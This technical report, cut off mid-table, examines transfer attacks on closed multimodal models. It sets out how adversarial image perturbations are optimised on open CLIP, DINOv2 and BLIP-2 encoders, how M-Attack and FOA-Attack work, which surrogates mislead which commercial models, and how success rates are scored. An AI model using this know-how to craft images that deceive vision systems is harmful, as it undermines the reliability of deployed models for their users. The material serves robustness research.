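# Surrogate encoder size, resolution and patch size in attacks on frontier multimodal models

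## How an open image encoder is used to attack a closed model, and what can be varied

An adversarial image is a picture whose pixel values someone has changed slightly, so that an AI model describes it wrongly while a person sees little difference. This report covers attacks on multimodal models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which accept images along with text and answer in text. Their makers keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) private, so an outsider cannot calculate which pixel changes would mislead them. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead calculates the changes on a surrogate encoder, another model whose weights are public, and then submits the image to the closed model, called the victim.

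An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. Open encoders range from tens of millions of parameters to almost two billion, accept images of different sizes, and are trained in different ways. An attacker must choose one or several. A large encoder might resemble the victim's encoder more closely, since commercial developers can afford large ones, but a mixed set of small encoders might do better, because a perturbation that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

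### Matching embeddings

The attacker starts from two pictures: a source image, which will carry the changes, and a target image, whose content the victim should report. Say the source shows a dog on a lawn and the target a plate of food. The encoder $f$ turns each into an embedding, and the attacker measures how alike the embeddings are by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

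The value is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. With $x$ for the source image, $t$ for the target image and $\delta$ for the perturbation, an attack on one surrogate encoder solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

No colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Most experiments on commercial models set $\epsilon$ to 16 on the usual 0–255 scale, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. Because the surrogate's weights are public, the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value slightly to increase the similarity. The attack takes many small steps in those directions and trims any change that exceeds the budget. The final picture still shows a dog on a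 lawn, but its embedding is close to that of the plate of food.

A perturbation with a budget of 16 is small but can be visible. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, asked people to pick out the perturbed pictures from a mixture of clean and perturbed ones. Participants flagged 42% of the perturbed pictures at a budget of 16 and 27% at a budget of 8.

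With $m$ surrogate encoders, an ensemble, the attacker averages the similarities:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(x+\delta),\,f_j(t)\big)$$

Embeddings from different encoders can differ in length and can't be compared directly, so the formula compares source and target within each encoder and averages the results. A pixel change that helps on only one encoder therefore affects the average much less than one that helps on all of them. Equal weights are the simplest choice, but *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lets the weights change from step to step, so an encoder in such an ensemble can have little influence on the result.

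The method goes back to AttackVLM, which Zhao, Pang and colleagues introduced in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). They transferred perturbations from the open encoders CLIP and BLIP to open multimodal models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and found that matching the image to a target image worked better than matching it to a target sentence.

High similarity on the surrogate does not guarantee transfer. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared matching whole images with matching randomly cropped parts. Whole-image matching reached the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the victims, because the perturbation overfitted to the surrogates. Surrogate encoders therefore have to be ranked by tests on victims rather than by how easily an attack succeeds on the encoders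 themselves.

### Encoder names, patch sizes and token counts

Nearly all the surrogate encoders in this literature are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into equal square patches and process each patch as one token, much as a language model processes pieces of words. In the name ViT-B/32, B stands for the "base" size class and 32 is the side of each patch in pixels. The larger classes are L (large), H (huge), g (giant) and bigG.

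The number of tokens follows from the input resolution and the patch size:

$$\text{tokens}=\left(\frac{\text{resolution}}{\text{patch size}}\right)^2$$

An encoder with 224-pixel input and 32-pixel patches produces 7 × 7 = 49 tokens, one per patch. At the same resolution, 16-pixel patches give 14 × 14 = 196 tokens and 14-pixel patches give 16 × 16 = 256. With 378-pixel input, 14-pixel patches give 27 × 27 = 729. These counts exclude the summary token that many encoders add.

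| Encoder | Parameters (image encoder only) | Patch size | Input resolution | Tokens | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 88 million | 32 | 224 | 49 | OpenAI's private data; another version on LAION-2B |
| CLIP B/16 | 86 million | 16 | 224 | 196 | OpenAI's private data; another version on LAION-2B |
| CLIP L/14 | 304 million | 14 | 224 | 256 | OpenAI's private data; another version on LAION-2B |
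| CLIP H/14 | 632 million | 14 | 224 | 256 | LAION-2B; another version on DFN-5B |
| CLIP H/14 at 378 | 633 million | 14 | 378 | 729 | DFN-5B |
| CLIP g/14 | 1.01 billion | 14 | 224 | 256 | LAION-2B |
| CLIP bigG/14 | 1.84 billion | 14 | 224 | 256 | LAION-2B |
| SigLIP SO400M/14 | 428 million | 14 | 384 | 729 | WebLI, Google's private data |
| DINOv2 S/14, B/14, L/14 | 22, 86 and 304 million | 14 | usually 224 | 256 | LVD-142M, images without captions |

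Smaller patches increase an encoder's computation but not its parameter count. B/16 processes four times as many tokens as B/32 but has slightly fewer parameters, because the two share the same transformer architecture and differ only in their input layers. The layer that embeds each patch has 32 × 32 × 3 × 768 weights in B/32 (about 2.4 million) and 16 × 16 × 3 × 768 in B/16 (about 0.6 million). B/16 also stores a position embedding for each of its additional tokens, which adds about 0.1 million parameters.

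The families in the table differ in training method. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures. The two encoders learn to pick out the right caption for each picture from all the captions in a batch, and the right picture for each caption. SigLIP also learns from captioned pictures, but its loss treats every combination of picture and caption as a separate yes-or-no question of whether the two belong together. CLIP and SigLIP embeddings therefore reflect what people write about pictures. DINOv2 uses no captions, so its embeddings reflect regularities in the pictures alone. During training, one copy of the network learns to reproduce the output of another copy that receives a different crop of the same picture, and to fill in the representation of masked patches.

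The letter "g" in an encoder's name can refer to two encoders of different sizes. Li and colleagues used ViT-g-14, which has about 1 billion parameters. The "G/14" in Zhao and colleagues (2026) is bigG, according to their list of identifiers, and has 1.8 billion. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists a "ViT-G/14" among its surrogates, a label that alone could mean either encoder. Comparing encoder sizes across papers therefore requires checking the identifiers first.

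### Which comparisons isolate one property

Developers released these encoders for other purposes, and few pairs differ in only one respect. The useful pairs are listed below, along with some that look useful but are misleading.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| B/32 and B/16, both trained by OpenAI or both on LAION | Patch size, and with it the token count | Encoder size, resolution, training data |
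| L/14, H/14 and bigG/14, all trained on LAION | Encoder size | Patch size, resolution, token count, training data |
| H/14 at 224 and at 378, both trained on DFN-5B | Resolution, and with it the token count | Patch size, encoder size, training data |
| B/32 from OpenAI and B/32 trained on LAION | Training data and length of training | Patch size, encoder size, resolution |
| CLIP L/14 and DINOv2 L/14 | Training method and training data | Patch size, approximate encoder size |
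| B/16 and L/14, both from OpenAI | Encoder size, patch size, token count | Resolution, training data |
| B/32 from OpenAI and g/14 trained on LAION | Patch size, encoder size, token count, training data | Resolution |

Even the clean pairs need careful interpretation. Any two of resolution, patch size and token count determine the third. Going from B/32 to B/16 quarters the area of a patch and quadruples the number of tokens, so comparing that pair cannot show which change mattered. The two H/14 encoders also differ in training, since the 378-pixel version went through an additional stage at the higher resolution. The victim's resolution matters as well as the attacker's, because some victims process images at their native resolution instead of shrinking them to a fixed square.

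The LAION series has a smaller flaw, which is that its encoders were not all trained for the same length. According to their identifiers, H/14 processed 32 billion training examples and bigG/14 processed 39 billion, counting repeats, but the g/14 that Li and colleagues used processed only 12 billion. Training length is similar for L/14, H/14 and bigG/14, but a comparison that includes this g/14 confounds encoder size with length of training.

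Readers will most often see B/32 compared with g/14, because both encoders are in the ensemble of M-Attack, the attack by Li and colleagues on which most later work builds. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single variable. If dropping g/14 weakens an attack on some victim model more than dropping B/32 does, the cause could equally be g/14's 14-pixel patches, the roughly elevenfold difference in parameters, or the LAION training data, which no other member of the ensemble shares.

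Adding or removing an encoder in an ensemble changes both the mix and the number of encoders, which confounds their effects. Swapping one encoder for another keeps the number fixed and tests the mix more cleanly, provided that the two encoders differ in only one property.

### How researchers count a success

The victim model answers in free text, so scoring an attack means judging whether the answer matches the target image. The two common measures both rely on a language model to make that judgement.

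To compute the attack success rate (ASR), Li and colleagues have the victim model describe the perturbed image and, separately, the target image. Another language model, the judge, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The ASR is the share of image pairs rated above a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at a lenient 0.3. In their instructions to the judge, ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 mean "related but not highly similar", with the same general theme but different descriptions. The same subject is required only for ratings of 0.5 or higher. A description of a cat could therefore count as a success for a target image of a dog, if the judge rates the themes as close enough.

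To compute the keyword matching rate (KMR), people first assign keywords to each target image, such as "kid, eating, cake". A language model then looks for those words, or near synonyms, in the victim's description of the perturbed image. Li and colleagues report the share of images for which at least a quarter, at least half, or all of the keywords match. If an image has four or fewer keywords, one match is enough to reach the lowest threshold.

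Images can reach the lowest keyword level even when the attack fails. When Zhao and colleagues ran AttackVLM against three commercial models in 2026, its ASR stayed between 0 and 3%, yet between 13 and 17% of its images reached that level, presumably because many pairs of ordinary photographs share a person or a tree. A KMR of 15% at the lowest level is therefore not evidence that an attack works. AttackVLM scored zero at the strictest level on all three models, which suggests that level is hard to reach by accident.

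### Why rates from different papers do not compare

The threshold alone can greatly change the ASR. Li and colleagues rescored M-Attack on 1,000 image pairs with GPT-4o as the victim, and the ASR was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5 and 23.4% at 0.8. Papers mostly use 0.3 or 0.5 for their headline rates and report 0.8 in supplementary tables. For M-Attack on GPT-4o, Li and colleagues reported 95% (threshold 0.3, 100 pairs) and Wang and colleagues reported 68.1% (threshold 0.5, 1,000 pairs). Both figures describe the same attack on the same victim, but a reader who overlooked the different thresholds might conclude that one team had better surrogates.

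The judge's ratings also cluster at a few values. In the rescoring by Li and colleagues, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 gave identical rates, and so did 0.6 and 0.7. When many ratings equal the threshold, the rate depends on whether a paper counts ratings "above" it or "at least" equal to it, and another team rebuilding the evaluation can easily miss this detail.

Raising the threshold does not lower the success rates of all attacks equally. On Claude 3.5, an older attack called AnyAttack had a higher success rate than M-Attack at a threshold of 0.3 (21.1% versus 19.4%) but a lower one at 0.5 (4.6% versus 5.5%). Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but they show that the ranking of two methods may change with the threshold.

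The judge also varies between papers. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol for current victims and GPT-4o for older ones, so two rates in their paper may come from different judges. The images vary too. Zhao and colleagues took source and target images from the same competition dataset, whereas Yuan's team and Wang's team took their target images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

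Papers with matching set-ups can get similar results. Yuan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used 1,000 pairs, with source images from the same competition, target images from COCO and a threshold of 0.5. On GPT-5.4, they obtained 23.4% and 23.0% for M-Attack, and 37.9% and 36.9% for its successor, M-Attack-V2. This agreement suggests that the method of measurement is sound and that most of the disagreement between papers comes from differences in protocol. The safest evidence for the effect of the surrogate encoder is still a comparison within one paper, where one team changed only the encoder.

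### Sampling error with 100 image pairs

Many of the experiments on surrogate encoders use only 100 image pairs, since every test of a commercial model costs money. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ pairs, the usual 95% interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a 67% success rate measured on 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.047 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 76%. With 1,000 pairs, the interval extends only about 3 points either way. The formula is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%, but even an attack that fails on all 100 pairs could have a true success rate of 3%.

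The difference between two encoders' rates is less certain than either rate. If two rates near 67% come from separate sets of 100 pairs, the interval for their difference is about 13 points either way. Testing both encoders on the same pairs narrows the interval, especially when the outcomes rarely disagree. For example, if the rates are 67% and 73% and the two attacks disagree on 20 of the 100 pairs, the interval is about 9 points either way and the 6-point lead may be chance. If they disagree on only 8 pairs, the interval is about 5 points either way and the lead is probably real. Tables that list only the overall rates omit the number of disagreements, so a lead of 5 or 6 points in such a table deserves little weight.

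The interval also assumes that the 100 pairs are a fair sample, but they may be easier than those in a larger set. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, the ASR of M-Attack-V2 fell on all five victims they retested, for example from 60% to 53% on GPT-6 Astra and from 76% to 61% on GPT-6 Luna. A pair may be easier to attack if its two images are more alike. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that source and target images were slightly more similar in successful attacks than in failed ones on all 12 victims tested, although the differences were small and the analysis cannot establish a cause.

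Results also vary when a measurement is repeated. Zhao and colleagues report rates of 60, 68 and 69% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra under nominally the same setting. They queried the model with its default sampling, so it can describe the same image differently each time.

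## Three CLIP encoders, used alone and with one removed

Li and colleagues built M-Attack on three CLIP encoders: OpenAI's B/16 and B/32, and the LAION-trained g/14. Researchers have measured what each encoder contributes by attacking with it alone and by removing it and attacking with the other two. Both methods give broadly similar results for which encoder matters for which victim, but published success rates for a single encoder range from about 2% to about 70% on the same victim at the same threshold.

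### How M-Attack matches random crops

M-Attack began as a study of failed attacks. Li and colleagues found that the failed perturbations had almost uniformly distributed values and lacked recognisable detail. The victim models ignored them or described them vaguely.

Their remedy was to match parts of the two pictures. At every step, M-Attack cuts a random crop out of the picture it is perturbing, resizes the crop to the encoder's input resolution, and moves its embedding towards that of a random crop of the target image. A variant uses the whole target image instead. With $T_s$ and $T_t$ for the crops drawn at a given step, the objective becomes

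$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(T_s(x+\delta)),\,f_j(T_t(t))\big)$$

Because the crops change at every step, the perturbation has to resemble the target's content in many different crops of the image. A pattern that works only when the encoder processes the full image helps little.

Cropping also varies how much of the original picture each encoder's patches cover. When M-Attack resizes a crop with half the picture's area, it enlarges the crop by a factor of about 1.4 per side, so a 32-pixel patch covers a square about 23 original pixels wide. Within any given crop, B/32's patches are still twice as wide as B/16's.

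The patch grid also makes the gradients sensitive to small shifts in the source crop. Zhao and colleagues held the target crop fixed, drew two overlapping source crops and compared the gradients in the area they shared. The cosine similarity of the gradients fell below 0.1 once the overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) dropped under 0.8. ResNet-50, a convolutional network without patches, gave consistent gradients under the same shifts. A shift of a few pixels changes which pixels fall into the same patch, which alters the gradient throughout the picture. Successive steps of M-Attack therefore push the perturbation in nearly unrelated directions, and M-Attack-V2 averages several crops per step to reduce the problem.

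In a later summary of the work, Li and colleagues report that cropping and the ensemble together improve success by more than the sum of their separate effects. An encoder may therefore contribute much more to M-Attack than to an attack that matches whole images.

### What FOA-Attack changes

*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed results for the three encoders. Its method, FOA-Attack, keeps M-Attack's three encoders and random crops. M-Attack compares one embedding per crop, while FOA-Attack also compares the tokens of individual patches, which it first condenses into three or five cluster centres per picture. It then pairs the centres of the perturbed picture with those of the target image so that the total difference between them is as small as possible, a calculation known as optimal transport.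 Every encoder ends up with the same number of centres, so g/14 does not gain influence from having more patches than B/32 (256 against 49).

FOA-Attack also adjusts the weight of each encoder as it goes. After each step it divides the encoder's current loss by its previous loss to get a ratio $S_i$, and sets the weight to

$$w_i=m\,\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{S_j}}$$

An encoder whose loss is falling quickly has a low ratio and receives less weight. The weights should stay close to equal. If one encoder's loss falls by 5% in a step and another's by 1%, their weights differ by only about 4%. Random crops can cause larger changes in the losses, but these should largely average out. When Jia and colleagues switched the weighting off, ASR fell from 81% to 79% on GPT-4o and from 16% to 13% on Claude 3.5. With 100 pairs, both drops could be due to chance. For a comparison of encoders, FOA-Attack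 can be treated as three equally weighted encoders with a richer loss.

### Each encoder alone

Jia and colleagues tested AttackVLM with each encoder separately, and M-Attack and FOA-Attack with all three, on six open models and five commercial ones. The table gives the ASR (%) on 1,000 image pairs at a threshold of 0.5.

| Victim | B/16 alone | B/32 alone | g/14 alone | Trio, M-Attack | Trio, FOA-Attack |
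|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (open) | 4.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 38.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 9.7 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 52.6 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (open) | 31.4 | 11.3 | 46.3 | 68.3 | 79.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (open) | 27.7 | 9.5 | 47.1 | 67.1 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B (open) | 8.2 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 23.0 | 38.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B (open) | 2.3 | 1.7 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 5.3 | 39.7 | 60.3 | 75.1 |
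| GPT-4.1 | 17.5 | 6.4 | 42.4 | 60.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 15.8 |

The largest encoder, g/14, leads on all six open models and on the GPT and Gemini models. The order is different on Claude. Against Claude 3.7, B/32 alone succeeded on 73 of 1,000 pairs, g/14 on 12 and B/16 on 2. These rates are low, but with 1,000 pairs the gaps are too wide to be chance. The choice of threshold doesn't explain them either, because each victim model has the same leading encoder at thresholds of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8.

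The three encoders together beat the best single encoder by about 20 points on GPT-4o and by 22 on LLaVA-1.5. On the two Claude models, they gain only 1.2 and 1.6 points over B/32 alone, which is within sampling error. If these figures are right, M-Attack's modest success on Claude in 2025 came almost entirely from B/32, and the encoder with the smallest patches, which is also the largest of the three, contributed almost nothing.

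A different attack method can raise the success rate without any change to the encoders. With the same three encoders, FOA-Attack doubled M-Attack's rate on Claude 3.5 and added 15 points on GPT-4o. That 15-point gain is larger than the 11-point gap between B/16 and B/32 on GPT-4o, so a difference in attack method can easily hide a difference between encoders.

### Conflicting rates for a single encoder

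These single-encoder rates are hard to reconcile with other measurements. Jia and colleagues report 69.9% for g/14 alone on GPT-4o, while Li and colleagues report 2% at the same 0.3 threshold. Li and colleagues' rates for each of the three encoders on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 are between 0 and 2%.

Both teams obtained 86.8% for the full M-Attack on GPT-4o, on 1,000 pairs at that threshold, but their rates for the individual encoders differ by a factor of 35. A lenient judge or an easy set of images would have raised the other rates as well, and they were not raised, so the difference seems to come from the single-encoder attack itself.

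A second set of results in the paper by Jia and colleagues conflicts with the first. When they measured KMR on 100 images with GPT-4o as the victim, g/14 alone reached the lowest keyword level on only 7% of them. The comparison below shows KMR beside ASR at a threshold of 0.3, both in per cent on GPT-4o.

| Attack | ASR | KMR, lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, B/16 | 40.8 | 9 |
| AttackVLM, B/32 | 20.1 | 8 |
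| AttackVLM, g/14 | 69.9 | 7 |
| AdvDiffVLM | 3.2 | 2 |
| SSA-CWA | 3.8 | 11 |
| AnyAttack | 40.8 | 44 |
| M-Attack | 86.8 | 82 |
| FOA-Attack | 94.8 | 92 |

The two measures are within about 7 points of each other for every attack except AttackVLM. It is very unlikely that g/14 alone made GPT-4o describe the right general theme in 70% of cases but mention even one matching keyword in only 7%, so the two sets of AttackVLM results almost certainly come from different perturbed images.

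Jia and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have generated the images for the ASR experiment with random crops, as M-Attack does, but with one encoder at a time. The original AttackVLM matches whole images, which overfits to the surrogate encoder, so one would expect it to have rates near zero. This is a guess, and some other difference in settings could also be the cause.

The ensemble's reported benefit differs widely between two sets of figures. On GPT-4o, adding B/16 and B/32 to g/14 and switching to M-Attack raised success from 2% to 95% in one set and from 70% to 87% in the other. The first set suggests that a single encoder is nearly useless, and the second that one well-chosen encoder accounts for most of the success. The ranking of the three encoders is less affected by this discrepancy, because all three presumably went through the same procedure, whatever it was,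 but it still rests on one team's runs.

### Single encoders on current models

Zhao and colleagues ran the same baselines on six commercial models available in 2026. The table shows the ASR in per cent on 100 pairs at a threshold of 0.3.

| Victim | B/16 alone | B/32 alone | LAION-trained encoder alone | Trio, M-Attack | Trio, FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 44 |
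| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 85 | 87 |
| Grok 4.7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 95 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88 | 92 |

No encoder exceeds 5% when used alone, and the data are insufficient to rank them. The third encoder, which Zhao and colleagues label only "Laion", may be bigG rather than g/14.

The encoders still scored similarly when tested on more images. On 1,000 pairs, with Claude left out, the rates ran from 1 to 4%. The widest gap among fifteen comparisons was on Grok 4.7, where B/16 scored 4% and B/32 scored 2%. All three encoders also reached the lowest keyword level on 9 to 11% of images, whichever model was the victim, which probably reflects chance matches. An encoder that scores 2% in this test could still contribute a great deal to an ensemble.

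These results support the low figures of Li and colleagues over the high ones of Jia and colleagues, but only indirectly, since the victim models differ. Single encoders fail even on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which offer almost no resistance to the three encoders together. Newer GPT models may resist attacks that worked on GPT-4o, but that cannot fully explain why single encoders fail.

Adding encoders is also not enough by itself. Zhao and colleagues tested SGHA-Attack, a 2026 method, using B/16, B/32 and OpenAI's L/14 together. It scored 4% or less on all six models, and 2% or less with B/32 alone. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SGHA-Attack, because its developers did not release the generated reference images it normally uses, and Zhao and colleagues had to use the target image instead. Even so, the three encoders with mixed patch sizes fell far short of M-Attack's results.

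### Removing one encoder from the trio

Removing one encoder avoids the floor effect because the remaining two can still mislead the victim often enough for differences to appear. Li and colleagues removed each of the three in turn and measured ASR and KMR on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. They attribute most of the success on GPT-4o and Gemini to g/14, and on Claude to B/32. The same encoders lead on the same victims in the single-encoder runs of Jia and colleagues.

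With all three encoders, M-Attack reached the lowest keyword level on 82% of images on GPT-4o, 75% on Gemini 2.0 and 31% on Claude 3.5. At the strictest level, the rates were 13%, 11% and 3%. An ablation can therefore show only a much smaller decline on Claude than on the other two, and almost none at the strictest level.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to patch size. They say that encoders with small patches add fine detail to the perturbation, and that GPT-4o and Gemini respond to this detail. B/32's coarse patches add the overall shape and meaning of an object, which Claude relies on more. An ensemble with several patch sizes would then produce a perturbation with both.

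Each removal changes something different, however, and the three are not equally good tests of this account.

| Encoder removed | Encoders left | What the ensemble loses |
|---|---|---|
| B/32 | B/16 and g/14 | Its only coarse patches |
| B/16 | B/32 and g/14 | 16-pixel patches, though 14-pixel patches remain |
| g/14 | B/16 and B/32 | 14-pixel patches, its only large encoder and its only LAION-trained encoder |

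Removing B/32 tests patch size fairly well, because the similar B/16 stays in the ensemble and the main loss is coarse patches. Removing g/14 takes away three properties at once. This experiment therefore supports the patch-size explanation for Claude better than the one for GPT-4o and Gemini, although Li and colleagues present them as two parts of one explanation.

Removing any encoder also reduces the number of encoders from three to two, so the informative comparison is between one pair and another rather than between a pair and all three.

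Li and colleagues also swapped BLIP-2, an open model that connects an image encoder to a language model, into the set of surrogates. The swap improved success on two victims and reduced it on Claude. The gains fit their account, since BLIP-2's image encoder has 14-pixel patches. But that encoder also has about a billion parameters, so its size could explain the gains too, and the test doesn't show whether patch size or encoder size explains the g/14 results. The drop on Claude is somewhat more informative, because it is a second case in which a large encoder with small patches failed to help against that model.

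### Patch size or encoder size

Jia and colleagues' single-encoder results allow a sharper test, if the ranking of the encoders holds despite doubts about the absolute values. Comparing B/32 with B/16 shows the effect of smaller patches at a fixed encoder size.

Going from B/32 to B/16 tripled the success rate on GPT-4o, from 5.3% to 16.2%, and raised it by a factor of 2.7 on both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. The same change cut the success rate from 4.8% to 0.1% on Claude 3.5 and from 7.3% to 0.2% on Claude 3.7. These results favour Li and colleagues' explanation, and they don't rely on g/14.

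Patch size accounts for only part of g/14's lead, though. B/16 and g/14 have almost the same patch size, 16 and 14 pixels, but success on GPT-4o rose from 16.2% to 39.7% between them. Going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches quadrupled the tokens from 49 to 196 and multiplied the success rate by 3.1. If the rate kept growing with token count at that pace, going from 196 to 256 tokens would raise it from 16% to about 20%. The other 20 points would have to come from g/14's nearly twelvefold advantage in parameters, its LAION training, or both. This extrapolates from only two points, so the 20% is a rough estimate. Still, patch size could explain the whole gap only if it mattered far more between 16 and 14 pixels than between 32 and 16.

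Among the open models, B/16 scored almost three times as high as B/32 on both LLaVA models, much as on GPT-4o. B/32 led by about 4 points on both Qwen models, and there was no clear difference on the two Gemma models. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL both cut images into 14-pixel patches, so the victim's patch size does not predict which surrogate works better. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, g/14 scored 26.1% even though B/16, which has smaller patches than B/32, did worse than B/32. Something other than small patches therefore gave g/14 its advantage, at least on that model.

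The larger encoder brought no comparable benefit on Claude. With g/14 alone, the rate was 0.3% on Claude 3.5 and 1.2% on Claude 3.7, far closer to B/16 than to B/32. B/32 did much better with a tenth of g/14's parameters, and the only properties unique to it among the three encoders are its coarse patches and low token count. It is unclear why these should matter. Claude may rely on overall meaning, or its image processing may smooth away fine patterns and leave coarse ones intact. Anthropic has not published the design of Claude's image encoder, so outsiders can't check either explanation.

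The finding may also be specific to the Claude models of that period. M-Attack succeeded on 17.9% of pairs against Claude 3.5 at a threshold of 0.3, but Zhao and colleagues measured 85% for it on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its rate on the strongest GPT model fell from 86.8% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, so GPT is now the harder family to attack. Zhao and colleagues added a second B/32 to their own ensemble partly because of its results on Claude 3.7. A new removal experiment would be needed to tell whether coarse patches still matter for Claude Sonnet 5.5, or whether any one of the three encoders now matters more than the others.

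## Transfer among ten encoders of different size and patch size

Tests on commercial models did not settle why g/14 did better than B/16 and B/32 on GPT and Gemini. With open encoders, researchers can run a cheaper test, in which they compute a perturbation on one encoder and then measure on another how close the perturbed picture has moved to the target image. Zhao and colleagues did this for every pairing of ten encoders, with 1,000 images, when choosing surrogates for M-Attack-V2. They switched off the attack's averaging over several crops and its use of extra pictures resembling the target image, so that differences in the results would come from the encoders alone.

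### How to read the matrix

Each row of the table is the encoder used to make the perturbation, and each column except the last is an encoder used to score it. The score is the average similarity between the embeddings of the perturbed image and the target image. The last column is the published row average. "OA" stands for CLIP encoders trained by OpenAI and "LA" for those trained on LAION.

| Made on | OA B/32 | OA B/16 | OA L/14 | LA B/32 | LA B/16 | LA L/14 | DINOv2 S | DINOv2 B | DINOv2 L | BLIP-2 | Average |
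|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OA B/32 | – | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| OA B/16 | 0.37 | – | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| OA L/14 | 0.34 | 0.45 | – | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| LA B/32 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.31 | – | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| LA B/16 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.34 | – | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
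| LA L/14 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.57 | – | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| DINOv2 S | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.39 | – | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| DINOv2 B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| DINOv2 L | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.32 | – | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 | – | 0.32 |

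Each row shows how well one encoder works as a surrogate. For instance, perturbations made on OpenAI's B/32 reach a similarity of 0.55 on OpenAI's B/16 but only 0.09 on DINOv2 L. The columns show which surrogates work best against a given encoder.

Comparing values within a column is safer than comparing values across columns. Two unrelated photographs can have a much higher similarity on one encoder than on another, and the matrix has no row of unperturbed images to serve as a baseline. Low values in a column may therefore mean that the encoder is hard to mislead, or only that its similarities are generally low.

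The matrix also has no error bars. Sampling error should be small with 1,000 images. If individual images' similarities had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval for an average would extend about 0.01 either way. The choice of encoders adds more uncertainty, because six of the ten are CLIP encoders and a different set of columns could change the ranking.

### Larger encoders within a family

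DINOv2 gives the best test of encoder size because its small, base and large versions share a patch size and training data but range from 22 to 304 million parameters. Their published averages are 0.37 for small, 0.36 for base and 0.29 for large. OpenAI's CLIP encoders also do worse as they get larger, with 0.36 for B/32, 0.34 for B/16 and 0.30 for L/14, but their patch size changes too.

These averages are not quite comparable, because each row leaves out its own encoder. The average for OpenAI's B/32 includes the B/16 column, where almost every surrogate scores well, and the average for B/16 does not. The remedy is to drop all three OpenAI columns and average the other seven. For B/32 this gives

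$$\frac{0.49+0.53+0.43+0.21+0.11+0.09+0.46}{7}\approx0.33$$

The same correction for each family, dropping that family's own columns, gives the following averages.

| Family | Encoder | Published average | Average on shared columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | B/32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| | B/16 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| | L/14 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
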